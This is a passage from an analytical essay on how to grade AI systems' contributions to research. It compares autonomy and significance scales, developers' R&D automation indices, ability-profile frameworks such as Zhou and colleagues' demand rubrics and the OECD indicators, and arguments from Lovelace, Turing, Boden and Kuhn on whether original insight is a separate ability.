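Joonkyung Lee and Jaehyeon Seo's paper on independence polynomials received a C2. An independent set is a set of points in a network, no two of which are directly connected. Physicists use such sets to model gas molecules that cannot occupy neighbouring places. Lee and Seo wanted lower bounds on a weighted count of these sets. Gemini Deep Think, a Google reasoning model, proved the inequality they needed for one generalization. Lee and Seo then turned to a harder case with two kinds of molecule, for which Aletheia produced an outline with the crucial ideas and several key lemmas. They worked out the details and found new, simpler proofs. The C seems right because neither the outline nor the proofs would have made a paper alone.

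Erdős problem 1051 asks whether certain rapidly converging series must add up to an irrational number. Aletheia solved it in December 2025, during a run on 700 Erdős problems then listed as open. Human experts checked its solutions and corrected only small inaccuracies, if any. Feng and colleagues graded its solution to problem 1051 A1 because it was new but too minor for a research paper.

The follow-up to this solution is the best argument for keeping the scales separate. Mathematicians extended the solution to products of more terms and asked Gemini Deep Think for an interesting generalization. It proposed one with only a loose argument. The mathematicians then weakened the assumptions, proved a still more general theorem and showed that it was the best possible. The resulting paper is a C2, which is higher in significance but lower in autonomy than the original solution.

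Anyone using a single scale would have to decide whether a C2 is better than an A1. If the autonomy grades are numbered 0, 1 and 2, and each step in autonomy is worth w steps in significance, the eigenweights paper (A2) scores 2w + 2, the independence-polynomials paper (C2) scores w + 2, and problem 1051 (A1) scores 2w + 1. The eigenweights paper ranks first for every positive w, but problem 1051 ranks above the independence-polynomials paper if w is greater than 1 and below it if w is less than 1. No mathematical fact determines w. A company that wants to know whether it can run the system unsupervised would choose a high value, while a journal editor would choose zero.

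In Google DeepMind's results, the more autonomous work tended to be less significant. Feng and colleagues gave six results an A for autonomy. Only one of these, the eigenweights paper, reached Level 2 for significance, and four, all solutions to Erdős problems, were at Level 0. Of the other four papers at Level 2, two were graded C and two H. Inferring significance from autonomy would therefore usually have been wrong for these results. The sample is small, and the developers chose and graded the work themselves, so it does not establish a general rule.

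### How wide is Level 2?

Level 2 of the significance scale covers nearly everything professional mathematicians publish, which is the main complaint about the scale. A system could progress from writing a forgettable note to writing a paper that hundreds of mathematicians use and still be at Level 2. Feng and colleagues made the level broad on purpose, because a finer scale would also rank human mathematicians' papers and start disputes that nobody could settle. They call their own Level 2 results "very spread out in significance and difficulty" and warn the public not to read A2 or C2 as human-level mathematics.

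This is a fair defence of the grade, but the scale is still coarsest where gradual progress would show. Level 3 is clearer because mathematicians largely agree on the five leading journals, but grading at that level is slow because peer review in mathematics typically takes more than a year. When Feng and colleagues revised their paper in March 2026, they knew of no autonomous result that came close to Level 3. Two months later, OpenAI announced its disproof of the Erdős conjecture about unit distances. That result is a plausible candidate for Level 3, but the scheme requires mathematicians in the field, not OpenAI, to grade it.

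Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, rates the importance of the open problems in its FrontierMath collection as "moderately interesting", "solid result", "major advance" or "breakthrough". Feng and colleagues cite this as a similar scheme. Epoch rates the problem instead of the solution, so the rating can be made before anyone has an AI solution to promote. But a problem can look more important than its solution turns out to be. Most of the Erdős problems that Aletheia solved had been open for decades but were quite elementary. Rating problems also leaves out results that nobody asked for, such as a new concept. The best record would include a rating of the problem made before the attempt and an expert rating of the result made afterward.

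### Does inspiration count?

Critics can also reasonably object that the autonomy scale sometimes hides a cause of a discovery. Feng and colleagues grade work H if the AI contributes no mathematics of its own, even if a conversation with it led a mathematician to the key idea and the research might not have happened without it.

The rule follows normal practice among people. A colleague whose chance remark prompts a proof is usually thanked in the acknowledgments rather than listed as an author. Crediting everything that prompts a proof would also have no natural limit, since a textbook or a walk can prompt one too. The grade records who supplied the mathematics. Measuring how much AI speeds up mathematics requires a different method, such as comparing the time a project took with and without it.

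C and H can still be hard to tell apart. In parts of the independence-polynomials paper, Lee and Seo kept only Aletheia's statements and proved them independently. The paper stays a C because Aletheia had stated the ideas outright. If it had only reminded them of something, the grade would have been H. Outsiders can check that distinction only if they can see the exchange, so Feng and colleagues publish "human-AI interaction cards", which list who asked for what and who supplied which step, with links to the raw prompts and outputs. When OpenAI offered solutions to problems from FirstProof, a set of ten research-level problems, it acknowledged human guidance but did not say what it was. Outside experts could therefore check the proofs but not grade the work for autonomy.

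A paper on robust Markov decision processes, a model of decisions under uncertainty, is harder to grade. Feng and colleagues grade it H2, partly because the human authors could have supplied the AI's contribution themselves. The mathematicians had a bound good enough for the paper's purpose, but Aletheia found a significantly better one, the best of all the human and machine attempts, and it went into the paper. H is a reasonable grade for the paper as a whole but a poor one for that bound. Giving each main claim its own letter would fix this with little extra work.

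### Autonomy to do what?

In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, Ross King (2026) sets out six levels of autonomy for science in general. King built Adam, a robot that proposed hypotheses about yeast genes and tested them in its own laboratory.

| Level | What the system does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Calculations or searches on request | Everything else |
| 1 | One bounded task, such as analysing data | Define the task and interpret the result |
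| 2 | Several linked tasks | Control the programme and step in repeatedly |
| 3 | Chooses, runs and analyses experiments on a fixed question | Set the objective and the permitted actions |
| 4 | Forms its own subsidiary questions and hypotheses within a broad field | Set high-level goals, resources and review points |
| 5 | Identifies important problems and creates new concepts and methods | Do not intervene in the discovery process |

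King insists that these levels measure human intervention, not intelligence or scientific merit. In his view, a system at Level 3 can discover something important, and one at Level 5 can turn out results that are wrong or hardly matter. People may give a Level 3 system an excellent question and the right instruments, whereas a Level 5 system has to find its own question and may choose a dull one. King therefore wants reports to state autonomy separately from capability, generality, scale, reliability, scientific significance and risk.

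His definition of Level 5 does not quite follow this rule, because a system that can "identify important scientific problems" and create new concepts already has good scientific judgement, which is a form of capability. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) openly combines capability and autonomy in a scale of "innovation autonomy". At its top level, a system changes both the candidate answers and the concepts and standards people use to judge them. No current general system clearly does this. Combining the two makes some sense, because choosing the question is often part of the discovery. But such a scale has no place for a system that chooses all its own questions and chooses them badly.

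Autonomy scales also differ in what a system must do unaided, so a grade means little without the scale it comes from. The eigenweights paper has the highest autonomy grade on Google DeepMind's scale, which doesn't require the AI to choose the question. By King's definitions it looks more like Level 1 or 2, since people set each task and dealt with the results. The gap is even larger for AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Morris and colleagues give protein folding as an example of autonomy Level 4. King says that AlphaFold depends on problems that people define and that prediction alone is not scientific autonomy, which suggests Level 1 at most.

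The time an agent works without supervision does not measure the significance of its results. In *The Agentic Researcher*, Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues (2026) ran an agent for more than 20 hours without human intervention while it sent out experiments across several computers. They warn that the agent cannot guarantee that its ideas are new, and they leave researchers to check both correctness and originality. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, makes a similar distinction among closed-loop systems, which use their own results to choose the next step. Some rerun or refit a model to improve an internal score. Others revise a scientific hypothesis after a physical measurement or an independent check, so only they have a way to detect that the hypothesis is wrong.

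*Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026) argues that the main obstacle to autonomous science is the gap between what systems can propose and what people can trust, rather than raw capability. If that is right, reliability belongs near the front of King's list, because each extra level of autonomy removes a person who might have caught a mistake.

### How developers grade their own research

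AI companies have begun to publish autonomy grades for the work of building AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, explains why these companies do not rely on public benchmarks. On CORE-Bench, a system receives the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. Scores rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later, but only evidence from inside a company can show how much this gain in performance speeds up the company's research.

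Anthropic had earlier tried to supply such evidence in its February risk report, but METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, found that the report's section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of model use. METR criticized the sample size and the framing of the questions, and pointed to its own evidence that people answer such surveys inaccurately. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before fully automating it.

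In September 2026 Anthropic introduced its R&D Automation Index, which draws on work records, including Slack messages. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. None of the measured work was at AL5, where a system would have to find a problem, solve it and put the solution into use by itself.

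Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, writes that Claude also collaborates with staff on about 90% of their work. This figure is easy to misread because it includes the work that Claude leads. According to Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, more than 90% of the work is at AL3 or above, including the 26% that Claude leads. The share at AL3 itself is therefore at least about 64%.

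Using work records avoids relying on staff impressions, but Anthropic acknowledges that its own models made the ratings. A model may give the AI too much credit, or miss a decision that researchers made in conversation and never wrote down. Having people grade a sample of the same tasks without knowing the model's ratings would show how serious these errors are.

A share can also mislead when the amount of work changes. Suppose Claude led 1 of 100 equal tasks in February. If people still led the other 99 in August and Claude led 35, its share would have risen from 1% to 26%, even though people had handed none of their tasks over to it. An index can avoid this by holding the mix of tasks fixed. Otherwise, readers need the total amount of work as well as the percentage.

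OpenAI says that, by its own measurements, it has an automated research intern, meaning a system that works under human direction and can complete clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for each workday of human labour. This figure measures how much the agents run, not how much they achieve or how little help they need.

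The intervention rate is more informative. Over the previous six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. An intervention could be a small correction or the idea that rescued the task, so the rate does not translate directly into a C or an A. It also covers only successes, and OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge the outcomes. Still, people often steered tasks that would take a person less than a day, while the definition of an intern extends to tasks of several days. This is compatible with the definition, which requires human direction, but "intern" should not suggest somebody who can finish a project unsupervised. Fortune (2026) describes OpenAI's goal for March 2028, an automated AI researcher, as a system that could set its own research questions and experiment with less human input. On King's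 scale that would be a large step up in autonomy, regardless of the quality of the questions.

A smaller self-assessment is clearer about who made the ratings and what they rated. For *ZGCM-1* (2026), an open model for mathematics and web search, nine core contributors each rated 11 kinds of development task on five levels of autonomy. The assigned levels ranged from 2 to 4, and the team concluded that grading each task separately describes the work better than giving the whole process one level. The team also states that the levels measure autonomy, not productivity or the quality of the output. The raters were not neutral, since they were assessing their own project.

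None of these measures shows how much the automated work mattered. A model could lead a quarter of a company's research by fixing hundreds of routine bugs or by finding a better way to train models, and the second would matter far more to anyone worried about the pace of AI development. Anthropic plans to embed outside evaluators with access comparable to its employees'. These evaluators could sample the tasks that Claude led and grade the significance of each result, as Feng and colleagues did for theorems.

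## A profile of abilities instead of one level

A separate scale for performance still treats performance as one quantity. Yet the same language model may recall obscure chemistry, argue a legal point passably and miscount the items in a short list. A single level averages these strengths and weaknesses without describing any of them. Supporters of ability profiles therefore want to grade each ability separately.

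Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, illustrate the difference with an imaginary system that has levels 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four abilities. Its task demands levels 0, 4, 1 and 0 of those abilities. They predict that the system will fail, because the task needs level 4 of the second ability and the system has only level 2. Someone comparing overall levels would expect it to succeed, because the system averages 2.25 and the task only 1.25.

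A profile also removes the need to fix weights between scales, which ranking a C2 paper against an A1 paper requires. When abilities and task demands are measured on the same scales, each task's demands determine which abilities matter for it. A user who cares about one kind of task can ask how likely the system is to succeed at it.

### Scoring what a task demands

Zhou and colleagues began with written rubrics for 18 kinds of demand. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, critical thinking and understanding other minds, and five cover fields of knowledge. One of the remaining two rates how unusual a task is, because a model may have memorized a common one. The other rates how long the task takes, because ten easy sums are harder to get entirely right than one but need no more mathematical ability. A separate score, from 0 to 100, measures how hard the answer is to guess.

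Each rubric describes levels from 0 (none) to 5+ (very high), with three examples at each. For critical thinking, recognizing a familiar face in a photograph is level 0, explaining how a price cut could raise total revenue is level 3, and critiquing a study that claims to prove racial discrimination in hiring is level 5+. A task can score high on one rubric and zero on another. A puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that Anne has secretly moved might be level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

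To make level 4 in chemistry comparable with level 4 in logic, Zhou and colleagues used the rule of thumb that roughly one person in 10^(l−1) can answer a question at level l. About one person in ten can then answer a level 2 question, and one in ten thousand a level 5 question. They call the results ratio scales, the highest type in Stevens's classification, on which level 4 is twice level 2. A rule of thumb is weak support for that claim. Rarity among people is a poor guide to how hard a question is for a machine, but the rule uses it only to set the distance between levels. The test results then show whether machines do worse as the levels rise.

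Applying 18 rubrics by hand to thousands of questions would cost too much, so Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. Given a rubric and a question, it reasoned step by step and returned a whole number from 0 to 5. It rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, producing nearly 290,000 ratings. Five of the researchers checked a sample of 900, with three people rating each item and discussing large disagreements. On an index where 0.7 counts as good agreement, GPT-4o's ratings averaged 0.86 against the final human ratings. The lowest figure was 0.75, for knowledge of applied sciences. Comparing GPT-4o with raters who had not worked on the project would have been a harder test.

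### The success curve

The next step is to run a model on the questions and see how its success falls as one demand rises. Most questions make several demands at once, so a failure could have several causes. For a given ability and level, Zhou and colleagues therefore keep only the questions on which no other demand is higher. They calculate the share the model answers correctly at each level and fit an S-shaped curve to the results. Its simplest form is

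P = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(a − d)))

where P is the chance of success, d is the demand level, a is the system's ability and k is the steepness of the curve.

For example, a system with a = 3.5 and k = 1.5 has about a 90% chance of success at d = 2, 68% at d = 3, 32% at d = 4 and 10% at d = 5. At d = 3.5 the exponent is zero, so P is 50% for any k. Ability is therefore the demand level at which the system succeeds half the time, and a system with ability 4 should fail about half of all questions at level 4. In practice, Zhou and colleagues calculate ability as the area under the curve, which is nearly the same number if the curve starts near 100%.

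Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, had an ability of 4.3 in natural-science knowledge. It answered 62% of the roughly 3,800 questions that mainly tested this knowledge. Zhou and colleagues point out that repeating the 699 questions at level 5 hundreds of times would lower this average to below 40%. The model's ability and its success rate at each level would stay the same, so the ability measure does not depend on the mix of questions in the way an ordinary benchmark score does.

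The 15 models tested ranked differently on different abilities. Larger models had more knowledge. Models trained to reason at length before answering did better at logic, mathematics and picking out relevant information. They also seemed better at understanding other minds, although only about 300 questions tested that. A small reasoning model can therefore be ahead of a much larger model in logic but behind it in knowledge, and a single level can't show both differences.

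The same ratings show what benchmarks measure. One set of civil service examination questions is supposed to test logical reasoning, but it also makes considerable demands on nearly every other ability, so a low score doesn't show which ability the model lacks.

### Predicting success on new tasks

If the demand levels capture what makes tasks hard, they should help predict whether a model will succeed on tasks it has not tried. For each model, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier that used only a question's 18 demand levels and its guessability. They compared it with two predictors that used the question's wording. One used word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers, and the other was a smaller Llama model trained to make these predictions.

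The measure, AUROC, is the chance that a predictor gives a randomly chosen success a higher probability than a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect ranking scores 1. The averages below give more weight to the more accurate models.

| Predictor | Questions from familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand levels | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Word embeddings | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
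| Trained Llama model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |

On familiar tasks, predictions based on the demand levels were no more accurate than the Llama model's, though they took far less compute. They were more accurate than the Llama model's when the test questions differed more from the training questions. The predicted probabilities were also close to the actual success rates, with an average error of about two percentage points on new tasks and four on new benchmarks.

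This is good evidence that the rubrics describe something real about tasks, but the results were weaker for OpenAI's o1, the most accurate model in the study. The AUROC for o1 fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks, while for GPT-4o it fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop for o1 to a shortage of questions hard enough to challenge the best models.

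Six of the demands, chosen for their importance to the predictor, predicted success about as well as the full set. Many abilities rise together, and a profile can probably be much shorter than 18 numbers and still be useful. *Nature* published the work in 2026, according to AlphaGalileo's *ADeLe predicts the success of AI*.

### The OECD's nine indicators

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has drawn up a profile of AI abilities for policymakers. It has nine scales, each with five levels, which the OECD still describes as a beta version. Level 1 covers what AI systems have long been able to do, and Level 5 covers every aspect of the corresponding human ability. To receive a level, a system must consistently and reliably show most of what the level's description requires.

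In the OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities*, an expert group rated the best systems of November 2024:

- Level 3: language; creativity; knowledge, learning and memory; vision.
- Level 2: social interaction; problem solving; metacognition and critical thinking; manipulation of objects; robotic intelligence.

The narrow spread results partly from the method. The experts defined the lower levels by what AI had already achieved and the upper ones by what remained, so the best systems were bound to land near the middle. Their similar levels therefore don't show that machine vision and machine creativity had advanced equally far.

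The nine ratings also do not describe any single AI system. The creativity rating is based on AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play board games, while the language rating describes models like GPT-4o. The problem-solving rating is based on programs that plan logistics or use formal logic to check designs.

Creativity has its own scale, which draws partly on Boden's work.

| Level | What the system does | Example from the OECD |
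|---|---|---|
| 1 | Imitates human work well enough for the result to be useful | Vary a recipe by sensibly replacing an ingredient |
| 2 | Produces valuable work that is also new, within the limits of the task | Write a story that mixes science fiction with the historical novel |
| 3 | Produces valuable, new and surprising work, far from its training data | Win a video game with an unexpected strategy |
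| 4 | Refines its work to suit a changing context, with the creativity of the general population | Write a funny, personal and appropriate wedding speech |
| 5 | Decides for itself what to create and when, and produces work that changes its field, like a world-class creator | Design a technology that disrupts existing markets |

Levels 1 to 3 grade the product by value, novelty and surprise. Levels 4 and 5 grade how the system works, and Level 5 also requires the system to have its own intentions and goals. As with OpenAI's levels, a system can therefore meet a higher description and miss a lower one. A competent wedding speech need not surprise anybody. Conversely, a system that produced an idea as important as Riemann's at a mathematician's request would fail Level 5, which requires the system to choose what to produce. If a machine had proved Zhang's theorem on request, the proof might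 have been graded Level 3, the same level as a clever way to win a video game.

The OECD lists scientific research at Level 5 of its scale for knowledge, learning and memory, next to making public policy and arguing legal cases, and not among the examples on its creativity scale. The experts reasoned that such work needs many kinds of knowledge and the ability to adapt in real time. A policymaker who wants to know whether AI can make scientific discoveries would have to read the knowledge and creativity scales, and probably the problem-solving scale as well.

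The OECD is not entirely consistent about language models. In describing its creativity scale, it says that recent models in a broader class that includes language models show novelty and surprise, but adds that most language models struggle to surprise. In its overview, it rates language models at Level 2, saying they cannot produce anything substantially distinct from existing human knowledge. The Erdős disproof that OpenAI reported is now evidence against that claim. The ratings therefore reflect late 2024 and are a poor guide to present systems. The OECD left agents released in 2025 to its next edition.

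### Ten faculties and a human sample

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind propose a profile that measures AI systems directly against people. They present it as a way to fill in the company's earlier Levels of AGI, which left the choice of tasks open. They divide cognition into ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

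Evaluators would first test a system on a wide range of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should stay private to prevent contamination, and an independent party should audit them and the results. A large sample of people would then do the same tasks under the same conditions, with the same tools. Burnell and colleagues want this sample to represent adults with at least an upper secondary education. Finally, the evaluators would work out what percentage of the sample the system outperforms on each faculty.

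A system that scored above the median on all ten faculties would match at least half the sample on each. A score below the median on even one would be a warning that the system may struggle with some ordinary work, however well it did on the others. A profile therefore shows the weakest faculty, which an average would hide. Burnell and colleagues test each system with its built-in tools, and they admit that this is like judging a person more intelligent for having a calculator.

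The framework is still a plan. The published profiles describe hypothetical systems, and Burnell and colleagues find large gaps in existing tests for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition.

The human sample also limits what the profile can show about discovery. Suppose one adult in 10,000 could make a certain kind of discovery. A random sample of 1,000 adults would contain no such person about 90% of the time (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90), so a system could outperform everyone in the sample and still be unable to make such a discovery. Burnell and colleagues accept that no practical sample is likely to capture the full range of human ability, and they ask for further scrutiny of any system that reaches the 99th percentile on every faculty.

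Hendrycks and colleagues use a similar human yardstick in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). They define AGI as an AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To measure this they adapt the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a leading account of human cognitive abilities, and test ten areas:

- general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics
- reasoning about new problems
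- working memory, storing long-term memories and retrieving them
- visual processing, auditory processing and speed

Each area contributes up to 10% to an "AGI score". GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, and both were very weak at storing new long-term memories.

Adding the ten areas' scores together loses some of the detail in the profile. A system with full marks in nine areas and none in long-term memory would score 90%, even though it could not learn a new colleague's name. The total works as a brief summary, but anyone deciding what to use the system for needs the ten separate scores. Burnell and colleagues object that earlier attempts, including this one, neither cover the full breadth of human cognition nor compare systems with people robustly enough.

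### Where creativity goes

These schemes disagree about whether creativity is an ability. The OECD gives it a scale, and Fang and colleagues make "Creativity and Innovation" one of their 14 domains, in the highest of three layers. Domains in that layer coordinate abilities from the layers below, such as memory and reasoning. This partly keeps the single ordered scale, with creativity built on simpler abilities. But Fang and colleagues based the order partly on how people develop, and have not independently tested whether the higher domains depend on the lower ones.

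Burnell and colleagues deliberately leave creativity out of their ten faculties. They reason that a creative product should be new and of high quality, but judgements of quality are subjective and differ between fields, especially for something entirely new. They add that novelty and quality may just be features of intelligent behaviour in general. They instead measure abilities that contribute to creativity, including generating many distinct ideas, knowledge of the world and problem solving. Hendrycks and colleagues have no separate area for creativity either. Their closest measure is a test of how readily a system produces ideas, such as uses for a pencil, which they classify under memory retrieval.

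Measuring abilities separately is a sensible way to find out why a system fails, but it can't show that the system combines them successfully. A person may produce dozens of ideas, know a field thoroughly and solve set problems well, yet never have an idea worth publishing. An evaluator would need to compare ability profiles with records of discovery to learn whether these abilities predict discoveries.

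Zhou and colleagues come closest to grading hypothesis formation, which they place under "conceptualisation, learning and abstraction", one of their 11 abilities. Level 3 includes noticing how the order of changes in light and temperature affects a plant's leaves and forming a basic hypothesis about it. Level 4 includes forming and testing complex hypotheses. One example at level 5+ is studying the plans of synthesizers, amplifiers and effects pedals and using their principles to design a new kind of electronic instrument.

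As with Bloom's "create", the ideas don't have to be historically new, and the plant hypothesis could be in any botany textbook. The ability is also hard to separate from others with current questions, because its ratings correlate closely with those for critical thinking and logical reasoning. In the benchmarks Zhou and colleagues used, hardly any question requires a new concept without also requiring careful deduction.

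### Few questions at the top

Zhou and colleagues concede that they had very few good questions at level 5 or above. At level 5, the best models still had success rates well above zero, and above 50% in some abilities. A model's ability is defined as the level at which its success rate falls to 50%, so in those abilities that level is higher than any the models attempted.

Zhou and colleagues make the curve come down by adding an artificial point with zero success at an imaginary level 20. This point carries half the total weight in the fit. They consider zero success plausible there given what the levels mean. By their rule of thumb, level 20 would suit about one person in 10¹⁹, which is far more people than have ever lived, so total failure is a reasonable guess. But it gives little information about where between levels 5 and 20 the model starts to fail.

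In an invented example, two models both succeed 90% of the time at level 5, but one has a steep curve (k = 1.5) and the other a shallow one (k = 0.5). The formula gives the first an ability of about 6.5 and the second about 9.4. At level 20, both have almost no chance of success. At level 3, where there are plenty of questions, their success rates differ only slightly, at about 99% and 96%. The model that is less reliable on easy questions gets the much higher ability, because its shallow curve also falls more slowly at levels where nobody has tested it. A handful of wrongly marked easy answers could have the same effect.

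Zhou and colleagues answer that the scales can be extended. They would keep the present rubrics and add a second set, from 5 to 10+, for questions rated 5+ on the first. New questions could come from very hard benchmarks such as Humanity's Last Exam. These would barely affect the results of weak models, which would fail them anyway, so old and new profiles would remain comparable.

That is a good answer for weak models and for expert knowledge. For strong models, the added questions would replace a guess with data and might change their estimated abilities a lot, so the present figures above 5 deserve little trust. The ratings would also need new checks, because some of Zhou and colleagues' human raters already lacked the knowledge to judge the hardest questions, and this problem would be worse at level 8.

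Harder examination questions would still not test discovery. Zhou and colleagues included only questions with an objective known answer, and excluded tasks with several valid answers, so that a program could mark them reliably. An open problem has no known answer, and the design of a new concept usually has neither a known answer nor a single valid one. The rule of thumb also stops working at about this point. Level 10 corresponds to one person in a billion, or about eight people alive today, and level 11 to fewer than one. Beyond that, no human success rate could set the distance between levels.

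An evaluator could still rate open problems using the wording of the rubrics and check solutions with a verifier instead of an answer key. If systems solved fewer of the problems with higher ratings, the success curve would extend to new results, at least in fields where solutions can be checked quickly. Otherwise, the profile would still describe only how well systems handle questions that people have already answered.

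## Original insight as a different kind of ability

Some researchers think original insight is a separate ability, which a system could lack no matter how good it became at recall and difficult problem-solving. If they are right, a scale that puts insight one step above expert work is misleading about how close a system is to insight.

### Lovelace's objection

In the 1840s Ada Lovelace described the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that it had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to tell it to do. Turing (1950) thought this was a fair conclusion from the evidence she had, but that it didn't show that machines in general can't originate anything. The Engine was a universal computer, so with enough speed and storage it could have imitated any later machine that did originate something.

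He also answered two variants of the objection. One is that a machine can never do anything really new, and he replied that nobody can be certain their own original work did not grow from what they had been taught. The other is that a machine can never take us by surprise, and he replied that machines often surprised him. A mind that grasps a fact does not grasp all its consequences at once, though people tend to assume it does, so just working out consequences can produce something unexpected.

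A program can produce surprising output without being original, though. Turing wrote a small program that answered one sixteen-digit number with another. He defied anyone to predict its replies to numbers they had not tried, but few people would call those replies original.

Later in the same paper, Turing made a more useful comparison, likening a mind to an atomic pile in which each neutron that enters sets off others. He suggested that most minds produce, on average, less than one new idea for each idea they receive, while a few produce more than one, so a single idea may grow into a whole theory. Suppose each idea leads to r further ideas on average. If r is below 1, one idea produces an average total of 1 / (1 − r) ideas, counting itself, which is 2 when r is 0.5 and 10 when r is 0.9. If r is above 1, the total can grow without limit.

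So an ability may look different in kind past a threshold even though only a quantity has changed. Turing said that the analogy proved nothing. But it suggests that even if insight looks quite unlike ordinary competence, it doesn't follow that more competence will not produce it.

### Boden's three kinds of creativity

"Originate" covers several different achievements, which Boden sorts into three kinds. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. In the 1980s, some medical papers linked Raynaud's syndrome, a disorder of the circulation in fingers and toes, to thick blood, and others linked fish oil to thinner blood. No paper connected the two until 1986, when Don Swanson proposed that fish oil might help Raynaud's patients. King calls this the classic example of discovery from the literature.

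Exploratory creativity finds new possibilities within a conceptual space, the set of rules and assumptions that defines what a field can produce. Transformational creativity changes the space, so that people can have ideas they could not have had before. August Kekulé transformed chemistry's conceptual space in 1865 by proposing that the six carbon atoms of benzene form a closed ring, when chemists usually pictured carbon compounds as open chains. Chemists who then looked for rings of five atoms, or rings with nitrogen in place of a carbon, were exploring the new space.

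Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, argue that language model agents can achieve combinational and exploratory creativity but not transformational creativity. They distinguish interpolation (working between known examples), extrapolation (going beyond them) and hyperpolation (leaving the dimensions in which the examples lie). For someone who has seen only the numbers 1, 2 and 5, proposing 3 is interpolation and proposing 9 is extrapolation. Proposing a square root of −1 is hyperpolation, because it lies off the number line, in a second dimension.

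Franceschelli and Musolesi's example of a machine at its best is GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model that found a new formula in theoretical physics by spotting a pattern in simpler expressions. They class this as extrapolation. An agent can also write new tools for itself, but the same language model writes them, so they expect the tools to fill gaps in the space its developers gave it rather than change that space. They concede that nobody has a good test for transformational creativity, which may become visible only when an agent does something like inventing a new geometry.

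### Output and process

The same paper separates two questions that people often conflate: whether an output is creative, meaning new, valuable and surprising, and whether the process that produced it is creative. Current agents fall well short on the second because they take no interest in a task for its own sake, do not keep learning from experience, and have no intentions of their own. The answers to the two questions can differ widely, as with seashells, since nature produces new and beautiful ones without intending to. Franceschelli and Musolesi conclude that intelligence may be enough to *do* something creative, but that on stricter philosophical definitions *being* creative also requires sentience.

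Scientific work should be graded primarily on its output. Marshall and Warren's finding about stomach ulcers would help patients just as much if an unconscious machine had made it. Some facts about the process also matter because they help predict future output. An agent that retains nothing from one project to the next will struggle with a years-long research programme, whether or not it is sentient.

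*How are Scientific Concepts Birthed?* (2025) objects that *The AI Scientist*, a system that automates machine-learning research from the idea to the written paper, offers no formal account of how its concepts form. The paper argues that this makes it hard to refine the concepts reliably or to challenge deep assumptions, which is a real drawback for anyone who wants to improve the system. But the lack of a formal account can't be what separates human insight from machine insight, because nobody has one for how Riemann came by his idea either.

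If the claim that insight is a different kind of ability rests on consciousness or intention, no machine discovery could ever be evidence against it. The version that matters for a grading scheme is that better performance on today's tests won't lead systems to produce new frameworks.

### Kuhn and the change of paradigm

The historian Thomas Kuhn drew the best-known distinction of this kind in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). He argued that most research is normal science, which takes place within a paradigm, a body of shared theory, methods and model solutions that researchers use to judge which problems are worth attacking and what a solution looks like. Normal science resembles puzzle-solving because the researcher assumes that an answer exists and that the accepted methods can reach it. When enough results persistently fail to fit the paradigm, some scientists may adopt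 a different one, which changes both the problems and the standards for solving them.

Kuhn would class Marshall and Warren's discovery of a bacterium and Zhang's theorem as normal science, because both came from accepted methods. If there is a difference in kind, it is therefore at the top of the scale, between solving an open problem and introducing the concept that creates new problems, rather than between expert recall and discovery. This makes the view easier to defend today, because a machine that solves an open problem doesn't refute it.

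Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* applies the distinction to AI. By the middle of the nineteenth century, physicists had a patchwork of separate laws for electricity and magnetism. James Clerk Maxwell replaced it with a single theory, which implied that electromagnetic waves could travel through space. These included low-frequency waves that nobody had detected and that later became the basis of radio. According to Asimov Press, a system trained on the measurements of the time might have predicted those measurements perfectly but would never have found radio. The essay warns of "hypernormal science", in which prediction within existing models keeps improving while the capacity to ask new kinds of question declines.

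The example shows that accurately predicting known measurements is not enough, but it leaves open whether a machine could have done what Maxwell did. One of his decisive steps was to add a term that made the laws consistent with each other, though no measurement had yet required it. A system that looked for consistency as well as accuracy would have had a reason to add that term.

### The straight-A student

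The most widely read recent statement of the view is Thomas Wolf's 2025 essay *The Einstein AI model*. Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, was responding to a prediction by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI would compress the discoveries of the twenty-first century into five to ten years. If current trends continue, Wolf expects "a country of yes-men on servers" instead.

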